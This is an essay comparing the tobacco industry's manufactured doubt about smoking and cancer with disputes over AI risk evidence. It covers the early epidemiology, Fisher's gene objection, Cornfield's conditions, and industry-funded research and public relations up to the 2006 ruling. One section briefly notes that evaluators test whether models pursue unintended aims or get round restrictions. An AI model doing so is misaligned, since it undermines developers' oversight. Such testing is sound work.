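# Tobacco Industry Manufactured Doubt and Its Possible Parallels in AI

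## The evidence on smoking and lung cancer, and the evidence on AI risk

Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that an interested party creates or amplifies to delay action, whatever that party believes in private. The standard example is the US tobacco industry, which kept the link between smoking and lung cancer in apparent dispute from 1953 until the 1990s, long after the evidence for it was strong. Some critics now accuse AI companies of doing the same with the dangers of their products, while others accuse the companies of exaggerating those dangers. Other people think most doubt about AI risk is sincere, because the evidence is hard to interpret.

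Honest doubt is uncertainty that arises because the evidence is incomplete or open to more than one reading. Outsiders can find it very hard to tell from manufactured doubt, because an independent scientist and a company spokesman can both write that the case is unproven and that more research should come first. More research is a sensible response to honest doubt, but someone who wants to delay action would also ask for it.

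The difference matters most when the signs of danger are ambiguous. A risk finding is any result suggesting that a product may do harm, whether it is a study, a test result, an incident or an internal report. If the risk findings are overwhelming, they are enough to refute a sceptic, whatever the sceptic's motives. If they are ambiguous, the sceptic may be right, and dismissing the objection as propaganda would discard useful criticism. But mistaking a delaying campaign for science allows the delay it was meant to cause. Judging a doubter therefore requires knowing how strong the evidence was when the doubt was expressed. For smoking, we can date the changes in the strength of the evidence fairly closely.

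### Looking back from the patients

In England and Wales, recorded deaths from lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis. Others blamed tobacco or dirtier air from car exhaust, tarred roads and coal fires. German researchers had compared the smoking habits of lung cancer patients and healthy people in 1939 and 1943, but English-speaking scientists rarely cited that work until much later, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*.

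*Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) used the same design on a larger scale. In this design, called a case-control study, the researcher starts with people who have the disease, finds similar people who do not, and asks what both groups did in the past. Between April 1948 and October 1949, twenty London hospitals notified Doll and Hill of their cancer patients. For each lung cancer patient, an interviewer also questioned a patient of the same sex and age group who did not have cancer, usually in the same hospital, which made 709 pairs. The study defined a smoker as anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year.

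Almost every man in the study smoked, so the comparison depends on the few who did not. Of the 649 men with lung cancer, 2 were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men without cancer. The odds of being a smoker were therefore 647 to 2 among the men with cancer and 622 to 27 among the men without it. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 14. For a rare disease, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, which is the rate of disease among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed. Doll and Hill did not report this odds ratio because the method was not yet in use. *When truth is unwelcome*, Thun's later commentary on the early studies, also gives a figure of 14.

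A ratio based on two non-smoking patients is weak evidence by itself. The amounts smoked are stronger evidence. Among male smokers, 26.0% of those with lung cancer smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of those in the comparison group. Doll and Hill worried that their interviewers, who nearly always knew the diagnosis, had led the lung cancer patients to report heavier smoking. To check, they looked at 209 patients whom the interviewers had believed to have lung cancer but whose diagnosis later proved wrong. Those patients' recorded smoking was similar to that of the other patients without lung cancer, so the interviewers' expectations could not have produced the result.

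Doll and Hill reported one anomaly and admitted that they could not explain it. Of the smokers with lung cancer, 61.6% said they inhaled, compared with 67.2% of the smokers in the comparison group, whereas the cancer patients would be expected to inhale more often if smoke in the lungs caused the disease. Doll and Hill also considered whether some common cause led people both to smoke and to develop cancer decades later, but said they could not think of one. They concluded that smoking was an important factor in the disease.

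Ernest Wynder, then a medical student, and the surgeon Evarts Graham had published a similar American study a few months earlier. Doll and Hill reported that 1.3% of the study's 605 men with the main types of lung cancer were non-smokers, against an estimated 14.6% of comparable hospital patients. They also reported that just over half of the cancer patients smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, against 19.1% of the others. Thun puts the relative risk in that study at nearly 7. Three smaller case-control studies from 1950 also linked smoking to lung cancer.

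Doctors were slow to accept the evidence, and much of their doubt looks honest. Most of them smoked. Doll and Hill smoked too, and had at first expected road tar and exhaust fumes to be the cause. Graham, a heavy smoker, initially saw no need for a study. There were also technical worries. Korteweg (1956), in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, called the signs of danger very strong but still saw the choice of a comparison group as a serious objection to reasoning backwards from patients.

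### Following smokers forward, and painting mice

The obvious remedy was a cohort study, in which researchers record who smokes while people are still well, then wait to see who dies and of what. A later illness cannot distort the answers people have already given about their smoking. Doll and Hill enrolled 40,701 British doctors, according to *Epidemiological science and cancer control*, and the follow-up eventually ran for 50 years. In the United States, Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society followed 187,783 men for 44 months. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) reports that smokers in their study died of lung cancer at 10.73 times the rate of non-smokers (95% confidence interval 8.02 to 14.36).

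Cohort data also showed more clearly how risk varied with the amount smoked. Burney (1959), writing as US Surgeon General, head of the federal Public Health Service, cited a follow-up study with lung cancer death rates of 7 per 100,000 among non-smokers, 47 among light smokers, 86 among moderate smokers and 166 among heavy smokers. People who quit had a lower risk than those who kept smoking, and the reduction was largest among those who had quit at least ten years earlier.

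Earlier experimenters had painted tobacco tar on animals, but critics objected that they burned the tobacco at temperatures no cigarette reaches. In an experiment published in 1953, Wynder and Graham, with Adele Croninger, used a machine that smoked cigarettes roughly as people do, collected the tar and painted it on the skin of mice, for 71 weeks on average. By Thun's account, about half the mice developed tumours, including cancers that the researchers confirmed under the microscope. Mouse skin differs from human lung tissue, and the experiment could not establish how many cigarettes would harm a person. But it showed that something in the smoke could cause cancer, which surveys of patients could not show directly.

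### Fisher's gene

The most formidable objection came from R. A. Fisher, who had invented much of modern statistics, including the theory of the randomised experiment. In *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking*, Fisher (1957) agreed that there had been a good case for further investigation but denied that anybody had settled the matter. Fisher argued that when two things go together and nobody has run an experiment, the supposed effect may be the cause. Early, unnoticed cancer might irritate the lungs and make people want to smoke. A third factor may also cause both, and Fisher suggested a person's genes. Today such a gene would be called a confounder, a hidden factor linked to both exposure and disease that could produce a correlation without causation.

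*Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (Fisher, 1958) compared male twins in Germany and found distinctly different smoking habits in 24% of identical pairs but 51% of fraternal pairs. A writer in *New Scientist* suggested that identical twins copy each other. *Cancer and Smoking* (Fisher, 1958) responded with data on 53 pairs of identical female twins. Smoking habits differed in 4 of the 27 pairs who had grown up apart and 5 of the 26 pairs who had grown up together, so copying could hardly explain why identical twins had similar habits. Fisher was right that genes influence smoking, but the twin data could not show that the same genes cause lung cancer, let alone that they cause enough of it to explain its link with smoking.

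Some of Fisher's other points were weaker and could already be answered from Doll and Hill's 1950 paper. Fisher remarked that anyone who blamed cigarettes ought also to believe that inhaling protects the smoker. But the difference in inhaling disappeared when Doll and Hill compared the lung cancer patients with all their other patients and allowed for age and sex. Fisher also pointed out that women had taken up smoking in large numbers, yet lung cancer had risen faster in men. Doll and Hill had noted that most women at the ages when lung cancer usually occurs had never smoked or had only just started.

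Fisher was also a paid consultant to the Tobacco Manufacturers' Standing Committee, which British cigarette makers had set up to deal with the health question. According to *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, the historian Robert Proctor suspects that Fisher was naive and did not mean to mislead anybody. That seems plausible, but it doesn't make the episode harmless. By the definition above, a company can manufacture doubt by amplifying an objection that its author sincerely believes, and the companies had good reason to amplify this one. The fee had no bearing on whether the gene existed or how much it could explain.

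### How strong the gene would have to be

In *Smoking and lung cancer*, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues (1959, reprinted 2009) asked how strong the gene's effect would have to be to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. Wynder and Hammond were co-authors, so the paper was partly a reply by researchers under attack, but readers can check the algebra themselves.

Suppose that smoking is harmless and the gene does everything. Count the lung cancer risk of a person without the gene as 1, and let carriers have *k* times that risk. Let *s* be the share of smokers who carry the gene and *n* the share of non-smokers who do. The average risk is then 1 + *s*(*k* − 1) among smokers and 1 + *n*(*k* − 1) among non-smokers, and the relative risk that a researcher would observe is

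*R* = [1 + *s*(*k* − 1)] / [1 + *n*(*k* − 1)]

The 1 on the top and the 1 on the bottom stand for the background risk that everybody shares. Adding the same positive number to the top and bottom of a fraction larger than 1 brings it closer to 1. So *R* must be smaller than *s*/*n*, however dangerous the gene is, unless people without the gene never get lung cancer, in which case the two are equal. If smokers have nine times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers, the gene must therefore be at least nine times as common among smokers.

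This requirement is very hard to meet. If 10% of non-smokers carry the gene, at least 90% of smokers must carry it. If 12% of non-smokers do, the figure for smokers is 108%, which is impossible. These figures assume the case most favorable to Fisher. If carriers instead have 20 times the normal risk, and 5% of non-smokers and 45% of smokers carry the gene, it is still nine times as common among smokers. But smokers' average risk is 1 + 0.45 × 19 = 9.55, that of non-smokers is 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.95, and the ratio is only 4.9. For the ratio to reach 9, about 87% of smokers would have to be carriers, more than 17 times the share among non-smokers.

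The gene must also multiply the risk of lung cancer at least ninefold, because *R* could not exceed *k* even if every smoker carried it. *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2014) sets out both conditions formally. A gene that only just met both would still not explain the whole association. If its links to smoking and to lung cancer are each 10.73, Hammond and Horn's figure, the formula in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* gives (10.73 × 10.73) / (10.73 + 10.73 − 1), or 5.63, about half of what the gene has to explain. To explain all of it with two equally strong links, each must be about 21.

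The dose figures make the gene hypothesis harder to defend. Burney's heavy smokers died of lung cancer at nearly 24 times the rate of non-smokers, so the gene would have to be at least that many times as common among them. Fisher argued that the gradient with dose and the lower risk of people who quit added nothing to the original correlation, since any gene that sorts people into smokers and non-smokers might also sort them into heavy smokers, light smokers and quitters. This is logically fair, but the gene would then also have to predict how many years ago a person quit, reproducing the pattern we would expect if smoking caused the cancer.

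Geneticists eventually found something like Fisher's gene. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) describes variants on chromosome 15 that affect smoking and, separately, lung cancer. At a fixed level of smoking, two copies of the variant raise the odds of lung cancer by a factor of 1.7. By the argument above, a gene with that effect can produce a relative risk of at most about 1.7. Fisher was right that such a confounder exists, but it is far too weak to explain the association between smoking and lung cancer.

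Cornfield's argument depends on the size of the association, so it is weaker where the association is small. Hammond and Horn found that smokers died of coronary heart disease at 1.7 times the rate of non-smokers. Another survey, which Ding and VanderWeele cite, found bad temper 2.6 times as common among smokers. On prevalence alone, bad temper could therefore have explained smokers' higher rate of heart deaths, and a scientist who doubted in 1959 that smoking caused heart disease had better grounds than one who doubted that it caused lung cancer.

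Even a large effect is convincing only once the researcher has dealt with the obvious differences between the groups. Zhang and Small recall that the chemist Linus Pauling and a colleague reported in 1976 that terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C lived about 160 days longer than patients who did not. Randomised trials later found no benefit. The comparison had not accounted for how advanced each patient's disease was, and the vitamin C patients seem to have entered the count earlier in their illness. Hammond dealt with such differences in a later cohort study of smoking, pairing 36,975 heavy smokers with non-smokers who resembled them in age, race, religion, education, drinking, sleep, medical history and other respects. The smokers still died of lung cancer at 9.17 times the rate of the non-smokers.

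### The 1964 report and Hill's viewpoints

By the early 1960s the remaining uncertainty was about details. The Public Health Service had assessed the evidence on lung cancer in 1959, and it then published an expert committee's review of the whole literature for the Surgeon General (Public Health Service, 1964). *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, a historical study of how the committee reasoned, gives a combined odds ratio of 5.43 for 25 case-control studies, all but two of which found a statistically significant link. It also gives a summary mortality ratio of 10.8 for seven cohort studies, the lowest of which found a ratio of 4.9. The committee rejected two American Tobacco Company studies that had found no excess deaths among tobacco workers. Those studies compared people fit enough to hold a job with the general population, which includes the sick, and had no record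 of which workers smoked. The committee concluded that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men.

No single study had proved it, and the committee had to judge the evidence as a whole. A year later Austin Bradford Hill, the Hill of Doll and Hill, described how one might do that in general. Hill, in *The Environment and Disease*, listed nine viewpoints from which to examine a correlation before calling it a cause. Smoking and lung cancer do well on nearly all of them:

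- **Strength:** the relative risk was around ten.
- **Consistency:** different teams in different countries, using different designs, had found the same thing.
- **Specificity:** a cause that leads to one particular disease is easier to credit. Doll and Hill saw a link with lung cancer only, but the cohort studies went on to implicate smoking in heart disease, stroke and other cancers, so this one fails.
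- **Temporality:** people had taken up smoking long before they fell ill.
- **Biological gradient:** heavier smokers died at higher rates.
- **Plausibility:** smoke reaches the airways where the tumours grow, and its tar causes tumours in animals.
- **Coherence:** the causal reading fits the other known facts, such as the higher rate in men, who had smoked more and for longer.
- **Experiment:** there were the painted mice and, more loosely, the falling risk of people who quit.
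- **Analogy:** the products of burning coal were already known to cause cancer on the skin of mice.

Hill did not mean the list to be used as a scorecard. Smoking shows why, because it failed on specificity by causing more than one disease, which makes it more harmful than a cause of a single disease would be. Hill also did not think that statistics could replace judgment. Thomley's *Bradford Hill Criteria* quotes his lecture: "No formal tests of significance can answer those questions." Such tests only show what results chance might have produced.

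### The kinds of evidence about AI risk

The most direct evidence of AI risk is harm to users and the people around them, such as when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or a fraudster uses a model to imitate a relative's voice. Such cases surface through complaints, lawsuits, surveys and news reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, recommends formal systems for reporting such events after a model's release. It also calls on policymakers to consider evidence beyond observed harm, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), simulations, modelling and historical cases.

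Much of the technical evidence on AI risk comes from controlled tests, in which an evaluator gives a model a task in an artificial setting and records whether it can, for example, find a security flaw, help with a dangerous experiment or get round a restriction. Some tests look for misalignment, which occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Frontier AI companies (those that develop the most capable general-purpose models) run many of these tests themselves and publish results in system cards, which describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards. A test can show that a model is able to do something, or that it will do it under certain conditions, but it is harder to infer how often the model would do it in ordinary use. Bommasani and colleagues say that a rigorous science of AI evaluation does not yet exist.

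Incidents are events outside a planned test, or tests that end up affecting the real world. They can involve models already on sale or models used only inside a company. For internal models, outsiders depend heavily on what the company records and discloses. Forecasts concern harms that nobody has seen yet, such as a loss of human control over very capable systems. They rest on trends in what models can do, test results, and arguments about how future systems would behave. Whether all this evidence is enough to act on is a separate question. Bommasani and colleagues write that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and in some cases irreversible harm, and that experts disagree about how likely this is. Experts also disagree about whether anyone can build an AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks, and how long it would take.

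## How tobacco companies kept the dispute open

### The plan of December 1953

In December 1952, a *Reader's Digest* article called "Cancer by the Carton" frightened American smokers. By late 1953, cigarette sales had dipped and newspapers were reporting that cigarette tar gave mice cancer. In mid-December, Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, gathered the heads of rival companies at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, to plan a joint response.

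The companies agreed not to compete over health. According to a Hill & Knowlton planning memo, no company would claim that a filter, better tobacco or a longer cigarette made its brand less likely to cause "you-know-what". Such a claim would have helped one brand by implying that the others were dangerous. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit quoted the memo in *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009), a ruling in the federal government's later lawsuit against the industry.

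John Hill, the head of the firm, thought flat denial would fail. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, he persuaded the chief executives that they should support science, not shun it, and amplify the scientists who doubted the link with disease. A professor's doubts would carry more weight than a cigarette company's, and the historian Allan Brandt argues that the plan depended on creating conflicts of interest between the industry and universities.

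On 4 January 1954 the companies ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers, reaching an estimated 43 million people. They wrote that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities disagreed about which was to blame, and that there was no proof that smoking was one of them. They said they believed their products did not harm health. They also promised to cooperate with public health officials and announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee to fund research.

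Some of this was defensible at the time, because a company could honestly say that the authorities disagreed. When the Frank Statement appeared, the large cohort studies had not yet published any results. Kessler (2006), the trial judge in the federal case *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, found that scientists had not reached a consensus before the Surgeon General's report of 1964. But the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit noted that the industry kept to this "open question" position for more than forty years. The evidence changed completely over that time, which should have reduced any honest doubt.

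### A council that paid for real science

The research committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, was the companies' best evidence of good faith. Its last scientific director, Harmon McAllister, described its grant process in the *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, testimony for the companies in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The council's staff prepared scientists' applications for a Scientific Advisory Board of doctors and researchers, who rated them. The scientific director then decided which grants to fund, following the board's advice very closely.

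The people involved included respected scientists. Clarence Cook Little, the first scientific director, had bred some of the first pure strains of laboratory mice, run the organisation that became the American Cancer Society, and helped create the National Cancer Institute. He was also one of the first scientists to suggest that genes might play a part in cancer, so he could have found a hereditary explanation of lung cancer attractive without prompting from a tobacco company.

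Between 1954 and 1999 the council spent about $317 million, nearly all of it on 1,335 grants and about 30 research contracts. Roughly 1,200 scientists at 300 institutions received grants for what was, by any ordinary standard, real research. They published at least 6,400 papers, many in journals as good as *Science* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*.

A large part of the council's money went to the basic biology of cancer, in fields such as immunology, genetics and virology, where a discovery would do little to show whether cigarettes were to blame. The two sides argued at the trial over whether this research was relevant to smoking, and McAllister's testimony on the question runs to about fifty pages. The council also paid a contractor called MAI about $12 million, mainly for experiments in which animals inhaled smoke. That is less than 4% of the total, although some of the grants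 also dealt with smoking.

Part of the drift has an innocent explanation. In 1968 an official of the National Institutes of Health, the main US government funder of medical research, told industry representatives that it too received few proposals directly about smoking and health. Scientists prefer to propose work that interests them, so a funder that waits for applications may get mostly basic biology. The official's remedy was to choose a qualified researcher and sign a contract for the specific work. The tobacco council could do the same, but contracts made up only about 5% of its spending.

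In the 1970s Robert Heimann, the president of American Tobacco, complained that the council's contracts broke the promise to let independent scientists direct the programme. Addison Yeaman, then the council's chairman, replied that the advisory board examined contracts as closely as grants. Heimann may well have been sincere about objectivity, and his complaint is some evidence that executives did not all regard the council as a sham. But if the council had taken his advice, it would have stopped the work that came closest to testing whether smoke causes cancer.

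The council was useful to the companies whatever its scientists found. In a January 1975 press release, the Tobacco Institute, the industry's publicity body, said the companies had committed about $50 million to research. A reader would naturally conclude that the question was open and that the companies wanted it answered. The council never acknowledged that smoking was a proven cause of any serious disease.

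### The lawyers' special projects

Alongside the grants, the companies ran a second programme, called special projects, in which their lawyers chose the research. McAllister's totals exclude it. Much of the public information about how the programme worked comes from letters between the lawyers. *The Alleged Racketeering Acts*, an appendix to the 2006 opinion, lists many of these letters with their dates. The appendix sets out the government's accusations, so it describes motives only from the government's side, but it also quotes the letters directly.

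In January 1967 David Hardy, an outside lawyer for the industry, wrote to a committee of the companies' lawyers, asking them to suggest people who could testify before Congress in support of the "open question" position. The letter also gave the committee members oversight of special projects that would be of "practical use" at the hearings. The lawyers therefore started from what a witness would need to say and looked for research to support it.

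In a 1968 letter, a Philip Morris lawyer proposed special project funding for a scientist whose application the council had rejected. According to the government, the scientist's data were likely to help the companies. In July 1970 Henry Ramm, the general counsel of R. J. Reynolds, wrote to a member of the council's scientific staff that a proposal still before the advisory board could "be treated as an approved Special Project" if the board did not approve it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that independent scientists decided what the council would support, because the companies could still pay for work under the council's name after the board had refused a grant.

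The companies jointly decided which research to fund and shared the cost. In 1973 a lawyer at Hardy's firm recommended two years of funding for Richard Hickey, a researcher who was trying to show that air pollution caused many of the diseases attributed to smoking. Brown & Williamson agreed, on its usual condition that the other companies took part. In the findings it asked the court to adopt, the U.S. Department of Justice (2003) described how each of six cigarette makers approved the lawyers' recommendations.

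Hickey may have fully believed the claims about air pollution. Nobody needed to ask for a particular result, because the lawyers could tell in advance what the research was likely to find. This is industrial selection, in which a company shifts a field's results by funding researchers whose honest methods already favour it. It is harder to detect than fraud because each study may be sound, and it lets the company say truthfully that it never interferes with its scientists.

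Another idea was to find something good about smoking. In 1967 William Shinn, of the same law firm, suggested supporting and publicising research on cigarettes as a relief from stress, even for people prone to heart disease. Shinn wanted to present smoking as "right" for many people. In 1971 a member of the council's scientific staff passed on a proposal from two Philip Morris employees for a conference on the benefits of smoking, and asked the companies' general counsel to guarantee the money.

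The programme also supplied expert witnesses. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit described trial evidence that the industry's joint bodies had funded special projects to produce favourable results and witnesses for lawsuits. Kessler also discussed several "special accounts" that the lawyers ran separately from the council. A scientist who expressed doubt in court or before Congress could therefore seem independent even though industry money had supported part of their career.

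### Asking for more proof

The companies founded the Tobacco Institute in 1958. Its press releases changed little over the years. In 1959 it attacked Surgeon General Burney's article on smoking. In 1961 it said that recent findings weakened the case against cigarettes, and in 1963 it called for a "crusade for research". Nearly two years after the Surgeon General's committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, the Institute still called the matter an "open question". In 1970 it ran an advertisement in *The Washington Post* headlined "The question about smoking and health is still a question".

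A demand for more research is reasonable if the people making it say what result would satisfy them. Otherwise it can continue indefinitely, because some mechanism will always be unclear and some group of smokers will always be unstudied. The companies could point to real gaps, since nobody in 1970 could fully explain how smoke made a healthy cell cancerous. But Doll and Hill had not needed to know the mechanism to show that smokers were dying of lung cancer at higher rates than nonsmokers.

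The companies also opposed some research. At the end of 1971 Helmut Wakeham, Philip Morris's head of research, wrote to scientists at four other companies about a study of smoking that Oscar Auerbach and Cuyler Hammond hoped to carry out. The National Cancer Institute was likely to fund the study, and Wakeham described this as "a matter of considerable concern to the tobacco industry". According to the government's list, the companies planned to send lawyers and scientists to talk the institute out of funding it. Auerbach and Hammond had already reported an experiment on beagles that inhaled cigarette smoke. The Tobacco Institute had responded with a press release saying that the American Cancer Society refused to release the data, a claim the government called false.

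The industry hid its role in some of the publicity. In 1968 *True*, a men's magazine, ran an article by Stanley Frank disputing the link between smoking and disease. The Tobacco Institute then sent reprints anonymously to doctors and civic leaders. The institute also taught company representatives the industry's message in courses called the College of Tobacco Knowledge.

The best-known sentence about the campaign, "Doubt is our product", comes from a 1969 proposal for cigarette advertisements. *Smoking and Health Proposal*, an article on SourceWatch, a wiki about corporate influence, attributes the document to Brown & Williamson, though writers sometimes credit it to R. J. Reynolds. The article offers only an educated guess at who wrote it. The author wanted to print defensive text in the advertisements, and reasoned that doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" about smoking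 and disease in the public's mind. Once there was a controversy, the company could put across what the author called "the real facts".

That phrase suggests that the author may have thought the companies were right, but a controversy created to protect sales is still manufactured doubt. The memo is weaker evidence about the whole industry than its fame suggests, because it is one unknown person's advertising proposal. A May 1972 memo from Fred Panzer, a publicist at the Tobacco Institute, to its president is more useful because it describes what the industry had already done for nearly twenty years. Panzer called this a "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", according to the passage from the 2006 opinion reproduced on SourceWatch. The industry also defended the public's right to smoke and encouraged scientific research.

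A holding strategy fails if any company, including one abroad, concedes that smoking causes disease. In May 1972, Yeaman, then Brown & Williamson's general counsel, found a draft statement on causation by the company's British affiliate, British American Tobacco, "somewhat less affirmative in tone than would be welcome on this side". In June 1977, the leaders of seven international tobacco companies met secretly at an English country house under a plan code-named Operation Berkshire. They agreed to keep treating the link between smoking and disease as a controversy, and formed the International Committee on Smoking Issues to coordinate their position across countries.

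### What the companies knew and held back

The companies kept the dispute open even though internal papers show that their own scientists did not believe the case against smoking was weak. In 1958 three scientists from the British industry toured American tobacco companies and research institutes. They reported that all but one of the people they had met believed smoking causes lung cancer, at least in the sense of being a necessary link in a chain of events. In 1963 Yeaman wrote in an internal memo that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. Kessler found that the companies had privately recognised the growing evidence before 1964, earlier than the date the opinion gives for a scientific consensus.

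A scientist who recognised growing evidence in 1958 may not have been certain that smoking causes disease, and one scientist's belief does not establish what the company knew. But the gap between private and public statements widened. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit described evidence that, while publicly denying that smoking causes disease, the companies acknowledged it internally as a fact.

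In 1969, M. Hausermann, a researcher at Philip Morris's Swiss affiliate, wanted to publish a description of a machine the company had developed for exposing animals to smoke at a laboratory in Cologne. Wakeham passed on the general counsel's approval, on condition that the paper said nothing "with regard to the effect of smoke on the rats". This was selective sharing, in which a company publicises real results that suit it and omits those that do not.

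A few months later Hausermann decided not to present a second paper, on how people's cigarette consumption relates to the strength of their cigarettes. According to Hausermann, a Philip Morris lawyer had objected to the paper because others might use it to argue for printing tar and nicotine figures on packets, not because of any error in it.

The companies sold low-tar cigarettes to people who worried about their health. Switching brands could reassure smokers who might otherwise have quit. But smokers who switch to a weaker cigarette tend to make up for the missing nicotine by puffing more often, inhaling more deeply, smoking more cigarettes or covering the ventilation holes with their fingers, so they take in more tar than the advertised figure. Documents at the trial showed that by the late 1960s and early 1970s the companies knew low-tar brands were unlikely to be better for health.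 For a time they seem to have understood this better than public health officials did.

### The same method against secondhand smoke

Secondhand smoke threatened the industry in a new way, because the companies could not say that a non-smoker had chosen the risk. In January 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama published a study that had followed 91,540 non-smoking wives for 14 years. Wives of men who smoked 20 or more cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about twice the rate of wives of non-smokers.

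The Tobacco Institute publicised a claim by the statistician Nathan Mantel that Hirayama had made a mathematical error. Hirayama replied that the calculations were correct. In July 1981 a Brown & Williamson lawyer recorded a conversation about two scientists who advised the German tobacco industry. Both reportedly considered Hirayama's finding correct, and one said that the Tobacco Institute had known this when it attacked the study. This is second-hand evidence of what the Institute knew, but it shows that at least one company had heard that the industry's own advisers considered the study sound. The public attacks continued.

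Critics of the research on secondhand smoke had stronger arguments than Fisher did. Cornfield's argument is much weaker when the relative risk is only about 2. Some of the wives might also have hidden their own smoking, which would produce a false link because smokers tend to marry smokers. Some independent scientists raised these points in good faith.

The companies wanted more such scientists. Lisa Bero, who studies bias in research, traces the effort to the 1970s in a chapter for the European Environment Agency. Bero notes that sponsoring, publishing and criticising research are expensive, so companies would be expected to use these methods more than public health groups. American companies paid for much of their research on secondhand smoke through the Center for Indoor Air Research. By the appeal judges' account of the evidence, the companies had created the center to make the work appear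 independent.

Philip Morris set up Project Whitecoat in Europe in the late 1980s, working largely through Covington & Burling, a law firm that also represented the Tobacco Institute. The lawyers looked for scientists with no previous connection to the industry and no public record on secondhand smoke, then paid them as consultants to publish, attend conferences and speak to officials and journalists. According to Philip Morris's proposal, the aims were to resist and roll back smoking restrictions and restore smokers' confidence. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, a study of tobacco companies at scientific events, describes the wider consultant programme as international.

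In the United States, the industry targeted the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which was assessing whether secondhand smoke causes lung cancer. Landman and Glantz (2009) report that Philip Morris used a "sand in the gears" strategy of political and administrative obstacles, with help from Thomas Bliley, a Virginia congressman. They estimate that the strategy delayed the assessment by two and a half years, until December 1992. The EPA never published a technical compendium planned to accompany the assessment. Glantz was one of the scientists whose work the industry tried to counter, so the account is partly an opponent's, but it rests largely on the companies' own documents.

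The EPA concluded that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer in non-smokers. Philip Morris then paid a public relations firm, APCO, to set up The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which began work in 1993. The coalition took up many environmental and health disputes so that its complaints about the EPA would look like part of a general concern for good science. It also recruited supporters from other industries. In an internal memo from that year, Philip Morris stated that its overriding aim was to discredit the EPA report and prevent smoking bans.

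Philip Morris also promoted a code of "good epidemiological practices". One proposal was to disregard any relative risk below 2. As a fixed rule, this would have excluded the EPA's figure of about 1.2 for secondhand smoke, however many studies agreed, and Hammond and Horn's figure of 1.7 for heart disease in smokers. A small relative risk can still mean a great many deaths if almost everybody is exposed.

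The industry's criticisms of the EPA had some success in court. In 1998 a federal judge in North Carolina ruled that the agency had chosen its evidence selectively and departed from its usual statistical standard. A higher court set the ruling aside in 2002 because the judge had no power to review that kind of report. It did not decide whether the science was sound. The companies were criticizing real weaknesses in one government report, but Kessler later found that they privately knew secondhand smoke was dangerous. The American Nonsmokers' Rights Foundation, a campaign group, quotes the finding: "Internally, Defendants recognized that ETS [environmental tobacco smoke] is hazardous to nonsmokers".

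### How the documents came out

For forty years outsiders could suspect most of this but had little proof. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The next month a box containing 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson's internal papers arrived at Glantz's office at the University of California, San Francisco. The sender used the name "Mr. Butts", according to *The Cigarette Papers*, a University of California Press book about the documents.

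Glantz and colleagues published their analyses in a medical journal in July 1995. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduced the series, and *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examined how lawyers helped select scientific projects. Both combined the leaked papers with documents from Congress and from a former British American Tobacco officer. That summer Henry Waxman, a California congressman, put internal Philip Morris reports into the Congressional Record's *Tobacco and America's Youth* (1995). Much of the material is routine, such as a 1970 report on a survey that asked some 500 smokers in Richmond, Virginia, which of five filter tips they liked best.

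Lawsuits produced far more documents. Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross sued the tobacco companies in 1994 and forced them to hand over millions of pages, which a public depository in the state has held since the case settled in 1998. In November 1998, the largest companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states and the District of Columbia. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, restrict their advertising and publish documents from the lawsuits. They also agreed to close the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research.

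The UCSF Industry Documents Library holds 14 million documents from tobacco companies, a kind of record that historians of other industries rarely have. The documents need careful reading because of how they were selected. An anonymous leaker chose the first batch, and opposing lawyers chose what to request in much of the rest. Employees and lawyers also destroyed some papers, according to evidence at the federal trial. A striking memo may record company policy or just one person's bad idea. The case against the industry is strong because the documents are consistent across companies and decades, and because a judge heard the companies' response to them.

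### The judgment of 2006

The federal government sued nine cigarette makers and two trade organisations in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act. Congress wrote the law with organised crime in mind, but it covers any group that works through a pattern of crimes such as fraud by post or telephone. The trial began in September 2004 and lasted nine months. Judge Gladys Kessler heard 84 witnesses in person, read testimony from 162, and received almost 14,000 exhibits.

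The companies defended themselves partly by pointing to the research council. They said that they had paid for thousands of papers, that the scientists had published freely, and that serious people had run the programme. In other lawsuits they used an argument that the historian Robert Proctor summed up in a talk as "everyone knew but no one had proof", according to Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007). The companies claimed that smokers were responsible for their illness because they had always known cigarettes were bad for them, but that the companies had not lied because the science had been uncertain.

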